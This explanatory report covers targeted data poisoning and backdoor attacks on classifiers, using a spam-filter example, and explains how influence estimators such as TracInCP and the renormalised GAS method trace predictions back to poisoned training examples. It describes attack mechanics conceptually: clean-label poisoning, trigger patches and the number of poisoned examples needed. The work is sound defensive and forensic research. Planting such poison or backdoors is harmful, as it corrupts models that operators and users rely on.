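# Finding the target of a data poisoning or backdoor attack from the training examples behind each prediction

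## Targeted training-set attacks and the task of finding their targets

A machine-learning model learns from examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training data has some control over what it does. In a targeted training-set attack, the attacker makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs, called the targets, while it works normally on everything else. A defender who has the training data can try to identify the targets from the model's predictions, then use the targets to find the examples that caused the wrong answers.

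Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to mark a competitor's email as spam. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, which rules out attacks that alter an email just before the filter reads it. But the retailer can send email to people inside the organisation that runs the filter, and some of those messages may end up in its next training set.

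Suppose the filter is a neural network. Its training set consists of emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate". The network uses many adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an email into a prediction. A loss function measures how badly a prediction fits the label, and a loss near zero means the network predicted the correct label with high confidence. For each small batch of emails, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program can save a copy of the parameters from time to time, called a checkpoint.

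The network uses the same parameters for every email, so a training step on one email also changes the network's predictions for others, especially emails it processes similarly. If the retailer's messages resemble the competitor's newsletter and are labelled "spam", each training step on them makes the network more likely to classify the newsletter as spam, even if the newsletter is not in the training set.

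### Kinds of attack

Poisoned examples are the ones that the attacker inserted or altered, and all others are clean. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls every attack at the training stage "poisoning". This report uses "data poisoning attack" more narrowly, for an attack whose target is an ordinary, unaltered input, such as the competitor's newsletter.

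In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a pattern called the trigger into the poisoned examples, and later into any input they want the model to get wrong. NIST dates the technique to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label and gave that label to any image with the patch. A backdoor would be useless to the retailer, who can't put a trigger into someone else's email, but it would suit a spammer, who writes the messages and could use the same odd phrase to get all of them through.

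Data poisoning and backdoor attacks usually differ in how many inputs they target. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates single-instance attacks, which target one specific input, from single-pattern attacks, which target every input that shares a pattern. Most backdoor attacks are single-pattern. Some data poisoning attacks fall in between because they target a subpopulation of inputs, such as all of one company's mail.

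Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls the labels can easily insert the target itself with the wrong label and let the network memorise it. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct to a human reviewer, and only their content is manipulated. This fits settings where outsiders supply the data and someone else labels it. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus tools decide what to call it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with changed labels, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) and other papers call dirty-label attacks.

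### Why overall accuracy misses the attack

Availability attacks aim to ruin a model's performance on all inputs. According to NIST, operators can usually detect them by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, because performance drops sharply. A targeted attack causes no such drop. If it makes the model get one more input wrong in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Often the target is not even in the test set. The competitor has not yet written next month's newsletter, for example, and an ordinary test set contains no inputs with the attacker's trigger.

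Shafahi and colleagues showed that a targeted attack can succeed while barely changing test accuracy. They took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images, and every attack succeeded. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit almost anything. When they trained all the layers, on a different image set, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

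Researchers therefore report the attack success rate alongside accuracy on clean data, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recommends. This rate is the share of targets on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Other wrong answers do not count. For a backdoor, the targets are test inputs with the trigger added. For a single unaltered target, the rate is meaningful only over repeated training runs.

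Some inputs are much easier to attack than others, so an average success rate can mislead. This difference also matters for detection. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They tried to make the model misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every run and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

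### Two identification tasks and the idea that links them

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) split the defender's problem into target identification, which is deciding which test inputs are targets of an attack, and poison identification, which is deciding which training examples are poisoned. They call the second task adversarial-instance identification. They knew of no earlier work on target identification beyond very simple settings.

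The organisation starts out knowing neither the target nor which training emails are poisoned, but finding either would make the other much easier to find. If it knew that someone had targeted the newsletter, it could look for the training emails that did most to push the newsletter towards "spam". If it knew which training emails were poisoned, it could look for the predictions that depend on them.

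A defender can look for the target by measuring influence, an estimate of how much one training example contributed to one prediction. A prediction's influence profile is the set of influence values for all the training examples. An attacker can usually add only a few examples, perhaps 1% of the training set or less, so those examples must be very influential on the target to change the prediction that the clean data would have produced. The target's profile should therefore contain an unusual group of strong values. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that predictions on other inputs tend to depend on many weak influences and very few strong ones.

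Suppose a spam filter is trained on 50,000 emails, 50 of them poisoned. It classes a supplier's invoice as legitimate because thousands of business emails each contribute a little, and perhaps one near-identical invoice contributes a lot. For a newsletter that the attack targets, some forty or fifty emails contribute far more than the rest. An ordinary prediction can have one strong influence, so the defender looks for a cluster of them. The defender can measure how much each training email influences every prediction under review, then rank the predictions by how pronounced the cluster is. The top-ranked prediction is the suspected target, and the training emails in its cluster are the suspected poison.

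This argument is plausible but unproven. It is strongest when a model trained only on the clean data would label the target confidently, because the poison then has to outweigh strong evidence. If that model would be unsure about the target, a little poison may be enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd concede that an attack on such an easy target could succeed with too few poisoned examples to form a visible cluster, and the easy targets that Xu and colleagues found suggest that this is a real possibility. The argument also needs influence estimates accurate enough to show the cluster, and many estimators are not that accurate.

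### What the attacker and the defender know

Hammoudeh and Lowd consider only attacks that succeed. This is a minor restriction, since a failed attack leaves no wrong answer to trace. They assume the attacker knows the starting parameters of any pre-trained model and, where the attack can use them, the clean training data and the training settings. The attacker does not know the random seed, the number that determines any random starting parameters and the order in which the training program draws its batches. The attacker therefore cannot tailor the poisoned examples to the actual training run and must make them work across many possible runs.

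The defender has the full training set, including the poison, and checkpoints from the training run, but needs no data known to be clean. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh's (2023) doctoral dissertation, keeps this condition. This is valuable because many other defences start from a trusted sample, which someone who suspects the training data may not have. The defender also does not need to know in advance whether the attack is a backdoor, or what the trigger looks like.

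The defender must choose which inputs to check. These form the analysis set, which is usually a tiny part of all the inputs the model could receive, and the method will miss any target outside it. The inputs do not need correct labels, because the method examines what drove the model's actual answer. An organisation can therefore check live email as it arrives. This may be the only chance to find a backdoor's target, since inputs with the trigger normally appear only when the attacker sends them.

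A defender could try to choose the analysis set by vulnerability. Xu and colleagues found that the inputs easiest to attack were those whose predicted class kept changing during training on clean data. The average attack success rate was 93.83% for these inputs and as low as 47.28%, for some classes, for the inputs that the model classified most consistently. However, their measure requires a model trained on clean data, which a defender in Hammoudeh and Lowd's setting may not have. It also predicts where an attack would be easy, so the defender cannot use it to determine whether anyone has carried one out.

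### What a known target adds

Knowing the target gives the defender evidence of the attacker's aim. If a filter misfiles only one company's newsletters, investigators can ask who gains from that. Hammoudeh calls this kind of defence forensic because it can support action outside the machine-learning system. He and Lowd give the example of stopping spammers through their payment processors. A target only hints at a culprit, since several rivals may have the same motive.

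Knowing the target also lets the defender tell when they have removed enough data. Methods that clean a training set normally need a cut-off for suspicion, which is hard to set because a strict one discards good data and lowers accuracy, while a lenient one leaves the attack working. A defender who knows the target can instead remove the most influential examples, retrain and check the target's prediction, repeating until it is no longer wrong. Success on that target follows from the stopping rule, so the more interesting questions are how much clean data the defender loses and whether other targets also recover.

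Other defences change how the model is trained, which affects every prediction even though only a few need protection. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote. Such defences are certified, meaning that they come with a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. Influence-based detection offers no such proof, but Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases where certified defences made up to ten times as many errors on clean data. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

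Scanners examine a trained model and report whether it contains a backdoor. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a scanner that NIST describes, trains a second model to detect backdoors, which requires first training thousands of practice models. A defender cannot tell from a positive result which inputs the attacker cares about or which training examples to delete, and backdoor scanners do not look for data poisoning attacks on unaltered inputs.

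### Scoring a ranked list

Both identification tasks rank test predictions or training examples from most to least suspicious. The usual score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the defender has flagged. For example, if a defender ranks ten emails and the only two targets come first and fourth, flagging the top four gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

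| Rank | Target? | Precision down to this rank | Recall down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 3 | no | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 |
| 4 | yes | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 |
| 5–10 | no | falls to 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/2 |

A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the ranks where targets appear. Here that gives (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75. If the two targets ranked first and second, the area would be 1.

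A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of items that are targets, because precision should stay near that fraction wherever the defender stops in the list. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this baseline as P/(P + N), for P positives (here, targets) and N negatives. With one positive for every ten negatives, it is about 0.09. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be no better than random if half the items were targets, but excellent if one in a thousand were.

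The baseline is only approximate for short lists, where chance has a larger effect. Random orderings of the ten emails above have an average score of 0.37, not 0.20. With 20 targets among 1,000 predictions, the average is 0.026, compared with a share of 0.020. Simulations in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) confirm that the random score rises roughly in line with the share of anomalies, although individual runs can score well above that share by chance.

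A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. When positives are rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the top-ranked predictions are negatives. If the only target ranks eleventh among 1,001 predictions, the AUROC is 0.99, while the AUPRC is 1/11, or 0.09. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common belief that AUPRC is always better for rare positives, and argues that the choice should depend on the use. AUPRC suits this use because it gives most weight to the top of the list, where a defender with limited time will look first.

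When an attack has a single target, AUPRC is one divided by the target's rank, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth. Averages over repeated trials therefore need careful interpretation, because very different sets of ranks can give nearly the same average. For example, the average is 0.75 if the target ranks first in two trials and second in two others, and 0.7525 if it ranks first in three trials and hundredth in one.

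## Measuring which training examples drove a prediction

An influence value estimates how the loss on a prediction would change if one training example were removed. To measure this exactly for one training email, the defender would remove it, retrain the filter and recompute the loss on the newsletter. If the loss rises, the email supported the prediction, and if the loss falls, the email opposed it. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute this loss against the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. For the targeted newsletter, the predicted label is "spam", so the retailer's messages should have positive influence.

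Doing this for every example is impractical. With 50,000 training emails, the filter would have to be retrained 50,000 times, which would take almost a year at ten minutes each. The results would also be noisy, because training twice on the same data with different random seeds produces different models, and removing one email usually changes the model less than changing the seed does. Another approach takes less computing: it trains models on random subsets of the data and fits a score for each example to the results. But Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that this can still take tens of thousands of models.

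Leave-one-out removal can also miss poison that is spread across many similar examples. If the retailer planted fifty similar messages, removing one leaves forty-nine that have the same effect on the filter, so the newsletter may stay in the spam folder with hardly any change in loss. Each message then has little influence by this definition, although together they caused the error.

### Estimators that use only the final model

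Static estimators work from the model's final parameters. The best known is the influence function, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They calculated how the final parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the loss on a test input. For training example i among n examples:

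influence(i) ≈ (1/n) · ⟨g(test), H⁻¹ g(i)⟩

Here g(i) is the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g(test) is the gradient of the loss on the test prediction. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A training step on example i moves the parameters in the direction opposite to g(i). If g(test) points in a similar direction to g(i), the dot product is positive and the step also lowers the loss on the test input.

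H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, because shifting the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, and that training has reached the bottom of the bowl. Simple models such as logistic regression can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model after removing each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

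Deep networks do not meet the conditions. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters also has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximated its effect without constructing the full matrix. The approximation can be unstable, and Hammoudeh and Lowd had to tune two of its settings to keep the calculation from diverging.

Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the Hessian by considering only the network's last layer:

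influence(i) = −(1/(2λn)) · (∂ℓ/∂a) · ⟨f(i), f(test)⟩

The features f(i) are the numbers the earlier layers compute from example i and pass to the last layer. The output a is the last layer's score for the example's label, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂a is the rate at which the loss ℓ changes with that score, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

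The formula holds because, once the last layer has finished training, the gradient of the loss on the training examples exactly cancels the gradient of the penalty. The layer's weights must then equal a weighted sum of the training examples' features, so the score for any test input is a sum of contributions, one from each training example. Yeh and colleagues rebuilt a CIFAR-10 network's outputs from these contributions and found a correlation of almost 1 with the real outputs. However, this correlation does not show how an output would change if the network were trained without a particular example. Poison can also change the features, which the method treats as fixed.

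### Estimators that follow the training run

Dynamic estimators use parameters from different points in training. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, which starts from the idea of crediting each training example with the drop in loss it produces. If a training step on one email lowers the newsletter's loss from 0.9 to 0.7, that email gets a credit of 0.2. With one email per step, the credits of all the emails add up exactly to the total fall in the newsletter's loss.

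Exact accounting would require the defender to know the newsletter during training. It also breaks down when each step uses a batch, because there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the batch's members. TracIn therefore estimates each credit from gradients:

TracIn(i) = sum, over the steps t whose batch contained i, of (ηₜ/b) · ⟨gₜ(i), gₜ(test)⟩

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step, b is the number of examples in a batch, and the subscript t means the gradients use the parameters at step t. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss from single steps.

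Saving the parameters at every step takes too much storage, so the same researchers also proposed TracInCP, which needs only occasional checkpoints:

TracInCP(i) = sum, over the checkpoints t, of (ηₜ/b) · ⟨gₜ(i), gₜ(test)⟩

The terms are the same, but TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, even examples that were not in a recent batch. This makes it slower in proportion to the number of checkpoints per pass through the data.

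TracInCP is a less exact record of training than TracIn, but it depends less on the order of the batches. Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of an email, one in an early batch and one in a late batch. By the time training reaches the late copy, the model may already have learned its content, so its gradient is small and TracIn gives it a much lower score. TracInCP gives both copies the same score because it evaluates them with the same parameters.

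TracInCP does not depend directly on batch order, which suits the search for poisoned examples because the attacker cannot tailor them to one order. Batch order still affects TracInCP indirectly, through the parameters in the checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that averaging over several trained models would reduce this effect, but they did not try it.

### An easy test that all four estimators fail

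Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the four estimators on a problem with a known answer. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "aeroplane". The zeros imitate a crude backdoor attack in which the whole digit is the trigger.

They chose frogs and aeroplanes because networks trained only on those pictures split test zeros almost evenly between the two classes. The misclassification rate on test zeros was 47.5%, the closest to 50% of all 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. When the training set also included the 150 zeros, the networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane. The training zeros therefore caused the change, and a good estimator should rank them highest.

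The researchers trained 30 networks of a type called ResNet9, each from different random starting parameters. For each network they picked a random test zero and ranked all the training examples by their influence on it. Hammoudeh's dissertation gives the average AUPRC for finding the training zeros:

| Estimator | Parameters used | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final | 0.029 |
| Representer points | Final, last layer only | 0.030 |
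| TracIn | From the training run, for examples in the batch | 0.140 |
| TracInCP | From the training run, for all examples | 0.309 |

A random ranking would score about 0.015, the zeros' share of the training set, so the static estimators did only about twice as well as chance. The dynamic estimators did better, but TracInCP's results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.260. None of the four estimators consistently placed training zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although the networks gave the test zero the opposite label.

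### The low-loss penalty

The estimators failed mainly because the networks had learned the training zeros too well. During training and at the end, the zeros' median loss was much lower than that of many CIFAR-10 pictures, often by several orders of magnitude. The zeros look alike and share a label, so a training step on one also lowers the loss on the others, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a group effect.

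A low loss leads to a low influence score because of the chain rule, which splits an example's gradient into two factors:

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ)

The gradient of an example's loss is the product of two factors. The first is how fast the loss changes with the model's output a. The second is how fast the output changes with the parameters θ, and it shows which parameters the example shares with the test input. When the model already fits an example well, the loss curve is almost flat, so the first factor is close to zero and makes the whole gradient small.

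Influence functions, TracIn and TracInCP all multiply by this gradient, and representer points multiply by ∂ℓ/∂a directly. All four therefore tend to give low influence scores to examples the model fits well, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty.

The logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, shows how large the penalty can be. Let a be the model's output, signed so that a higher value means more confidence in the correct label, and let p be the probability of that label:

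ℓ(a) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ), p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), dℓ/da = −(1 − p)

The size of the derivative is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.001 for a poisoned email fitted at p = 0.999, and 0.4 for an ambiguous clean email at p = 0.6. If the two emails are otherwise equally relevant to the newsletter, the poisoned one scores 400 times lower. Even if the clean email had a hundredth of the poisoned email's relevance, it would score four times as high.

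Static estimators are affected most because they use only the final parameters, and by then the model has usually fitted the poison. Dynamic estimators also cover early training, when the loss on the poison may still be higher than on the clean data. But they also multiply by the test input's gradient, which adds a second penalty because that gradient is small at any checkpoint where the model already predicts the final label confidently.

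Koh and Liang noticed that their formula assigns more influence to examples with high loss, and regarded this as correct. In an experiment on telling ones from sevens, removing the loss factor made many training images look more influential than they were. Removing one well-fitted email usually changes a model little, so their view is reasonable for single examples. But removing one of 150 training zeros also changes little, so even a perfect leave-one-out estimate might rank the zeros low. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that examples with large gradients have large effects on a model, but object that the estimators rely so heavily on gradient size that they miss groups of examples with small gradients.

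A common test of influence estimators could not have exposed the problem. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then ranked each picture by its influence on its own loss. TracInCP found more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points found less than half. But favouring high loss helps in this test, because an isolated mislabelled picture contradicts similar pictures and so tends to have a high loss. Poisoned examples that support one another tend to have a low loss, so the same bias makes them harder to find.

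### When lower loss guarantees a smaller derivative

Hammoudeh and Lowd's Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which a lower loss always means a smaller derivative. It covers models with a single output a, such as two-class classifiers, and requires a loss function that:

- is twice differentiable;
- is strictly convex, so its slope always increases as a increases;
- either always decreases as a increases, or is even, meaning that ℓ(a) = ℓ(−a).

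Under these conditions, if ℓ(a) < ℓ(a′), then |dℓ/da| is smaller at a than at a′.

If a decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, is lower at a than at a′, then a must be the larger output. Strict convexity then makes the slope at a greater than the slope at a′. A decreasing function never has a positive slope, so the greater slope is closer to zero and therefore smaller in size.

An even, strictly convex loss is lowest at zero and decreases everywhere to the left of zero, so the same argument works for negative outputs and, by symmetry, for positive ones. Squared error is one such loss, if a is the difference between the prediction and the correct value.

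The theorem concerns only the first factor in the chain rule. The second factor differs between examples, so a well-fitted example could still have a long gradient. In the experiment with the zeros, the second factor made little difference. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the median gradient lengths of the zeros and the clean pictures at each checkpoint, and the ratio closely followed the losses.

With more than two classes, the ordering can break. The usual loss then depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the length of its derivative also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Consider two examples in a ten-class problem:

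| Probability of the correct class | Remaining probability | Loss | Length of derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | All on one wrong class | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.45 | Spread evenly over nine wrong classes | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The second example has the higher loss but the shorter derivative. The derivative's length always lies between 1 − p and about 1.41 times that value, so such reversals occur only when the two examples' values of 1 − p differ by a factor of less than about 1.41. For examples with p = 0.999 and p = 0.6, the lengths still differ by a factor of at least 280, so having many classes does not remove the penalty.

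### Newer estimators

Later estimators are faster or more accurate, but the scores from the main ones still scale with the training example's gradient. EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Hessian, makes influence functions practical for large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found it about as accurate as the older approximation and far faster, but they acknowledge that influence functions are a poor guide to how retraining would change a neural network.

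EK-FAC changes only how the calculation handles the Hessian. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes an implementation that multiplies the test gradient by the approximate inverse Hessian once, then takes the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. A well-fitted example still gets a low score because its gradient is small.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the network as a linear model around its final parameters. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and averages the results over several models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that a projection with too few dimensions can hide the difference between influential and unrelated examples.

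TRAK uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, but the penalty remains because its formula multiplies each example's score by 1 − p, the same factor that appears in the gradient of the logistic loss. Park and colleagues train each model on a random part of the data, which can reduce the penalty for an isolated example because models that never saw it may fit it badly. This should help much less with fifty near-identical messages, because those that remain in each part still teach the model to fit the missing ones.

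MAGIC computes the influence function exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight and calculate how the final loss on a test input would respond to a small change in that weight. They fix the random seed, so the answer applies to one particular model. For plain gradient descent, the formula resembles TracIn's:

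influence(i) = sum, over the steps t whose batch contained i, of ηₜ · ⟨gₜ(i), sₜ⟩

MAGIC differs from TracIn in using sₜ, which measures how the parameters just after step t affect the test loss at the end of training. TracIn uses the test gradient at step t instead, so it leaves out how later steps might amplify or undo the change. MAGIC still multiplies by gₜ(i), so a step contributes little if the model already fitted the example well. In MAGIC, though, this scaling is part of the exact effect of a small change in one example's weight.

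Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because a calculation based on small changes becomes less reliable for large ones. Because the removals were random, the results do not establish how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a concentrated group of similar examples, such as a set of poisoned emails.

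MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether its results are valid depends on the training recipe.

Compute is a greater obstacle to checking many predictions. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each prediction, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An analysis set of 1,000 emails would therefore take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that need fewer passes than there are predictions. Each pass measures a chosen combination of several predictions, and the methods estimate the individual influence profiles from the results.

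## Scaling gradients to equal length so that poison stands out

Poison that the model fits well gets a low influence score because its gradient is short, even when that gradient points in the same direction as the target's. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing each gradient by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that every gradient has length one and only its direction affects the score. They call the result renormalised influence. The change works for any estimator that uses gradients.

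The dot product of two gradients of length one is their cosine similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for the test input is (1, 0):

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
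| Clean | (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The clean example scores 50 times higher by dot product. Most of its gradient is in the second parameter, which is irrelevant to the test input, but the gradient is so long that even its small relevant part is larger than the whole poisoned gradient. The poisoned example scores higher by cosine similarity.

### The GAS formula and algorithm

Renormalising TracInCP gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

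GAS(i) = sum, over the checkpoints t, of (ηₜ/b) · ⟨gₜ(i), gₜ(test)⟩ / (‖gₜ(i)‖ · ‖gₜ(test)‖)

The double bars stand for length, and the other symbols mean the same as in TracInCP. The batch size b is constant, so it does not affect the ranking. The learning rate ηₜ gives more weight to checkpoints saved when training took larger steps.

A defender computes the influence profile of one test input as follows:

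1. During training, save the parameters and the learning rate at evenly spaced points.
2. Set the score of every training example to zero.
3. Load a checkpoint. Compute the gradient of the loss on the test input, using the label that the finished model predicts, and divide it by its length.
4. Compute the gradient for each training example at the same checkpoint, using its training label, and divide it by its length.
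5. Take the dot product of each training gradient with the test gradient, multiply it by ηₜ/b and add the result to that example's score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the remaining checkpoints.

GAS differs from TracInCP only in dividing by the two lengths, so it takes about as long to run. The defender chooses only one setting, the set of checkpoints. In the test with frogs, aeroplanes and handwritten zeros, Hammoudeh and Lowd saved five checkpoints in each of the ten passes through the data. They based that number on the computing time they had and did not tune it.

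Because of renormalisation, GAS scores, unlike TracIn's, don't estimate how much each example lowered the loss on the test input. They are useful only for comparing examples or predictions with one another.

### Why the test gradient needs scaling too

At any single checkpoint, all training examples are scored against the same test gradient, so dividing by that gradient's length doesn't change their ranking. Renormalised influence functions use only the final parameters, so they scale only the training gradients. GAS, however, sums scores from many checkpoints, so the length of the test gradient determines how much each checkpoint counts.

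Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the test gradient to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still close to their random starting values, and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label from its final one. In both cases, the model does not yet rely on the features that determine its final prediction. Without scaling, these uninformative checkpoints would dominate the sum.

Suppose there are two checkpoints with equal learning rates, and the test gradient has length 10 at the first and 0.01 at the second. A poisoned example has cosines of 0.1 and 0.9 with the test gradient, and a clean one has 0.3 and 0.05. If the defender scales only the training gradients to length 1, the poisoned example scores 10 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 1.009 and the clean one scores 3.0005. The second checkpoint, where the poison stands out, adds almost nothing to either score. If the defender scales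 the test gradients too, the poisoned example scores 1.0 and the clean one scores 0.35.

### Results on the frogs, aeroplanes and zeros

Renormalisation improved all four estimators on the test they had failed. Hammoudeh and Lowd report these average AUPRC values for finding the 150 training zeros, with standard deviations over the 30 networks for the new versions:

| Estimator | Original | Renormalised |
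|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 ± 0.191 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 ± 0.144 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 ± 0.115 |
| TracInCP (GAS when renormalised) | 0.309 | 0.977 ± 0.001 |

Representer points had the largest relative gain, about 25 times. For them, renormalising means keeping only the sign of the loss derivative. GAS improved on TracInCP by a smaller factor, about three, but it had the best score and, unlike TracInCP, hardly varied between networks. All four renormalised estimators consistently placed training zeros in the top five. Renormalised influence functions still ranked most of the other zeros poorly, so removing the low-loss penalty does not fix every weakness.

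The zeros are an artificially easy case because they look nothing like frogs or aeroplanes, but the same problem is likely in real attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite research on shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features that happen to predict the label. That research found that networks often fit even sophisticated poison with unusually high confidence.

### Scaling each layer separately

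A neural network's layers can have gradients of very different lengths. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this for ResNet9 networks with a backdoor that made them classify aeroplanes as birds. The first convolutional layer and the final layer together hold 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient. On average, a parameter in those two layers contributed over 2,000 times as much as one elsewhere. The dominant layer differed between the two triggers they tried, a single altered pixel and a faint noise pattern over the whole image.

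GAS does not correct this imbalance. Dividing a gradient by its total length scales every entry by the same factor, so a layer that dominated before still dominates. If the poison resembles the target mainly in the middle layers, GAS could miss it.

The layerwise version, GAS-L, splits each gradient into one part per layer and scales each part to length one. At each checkpoint, an example's score is then the sum of its cosines in the separate layers:

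GAS-L(i) = sum, over the checkpoints t and the layers k, of (ηₜ/b) · ⟨gₜₖ(i), gₜₖ(test)⟩ / (‖gₜₖ(i)‖ · ‖gₜₖ(test)‖)

Here gₜₖ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer k. Consider a network with two layers of two parameters each:

| Gradient | First layer | Second layer | Cosine over the whole gradient | Sum of the two layers' cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test input | (3, 0) | (0.1, 0) | – | – |
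| Poisoned example | (0, 3) | (0.1, 0) | 0.001 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Clean example | (3, 3) | (0, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.71 + 0 = 0.71 |

The poisoned example matches the test input perfectly in the second layer, but that layer's gradients are so short that the match barely affects the overall cosine. GAS-L gives both layers equal weight and ranks the poisoned example first.

Equal weights can also do harm, because a layer whose gradients are mostly noise then counts as much as an informative one. On four published attacks, each version did better on one, and they performed about equally on the other two.

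### Removing influential clean data

In the test with the zeros, an estimator succeeds if it finds examples that Hammoudeh and Lowd planted. They also ran a test with no planted examples, in which they removed each estimator's highest-ranked examples and retrained the model to see whether its prediction changed.

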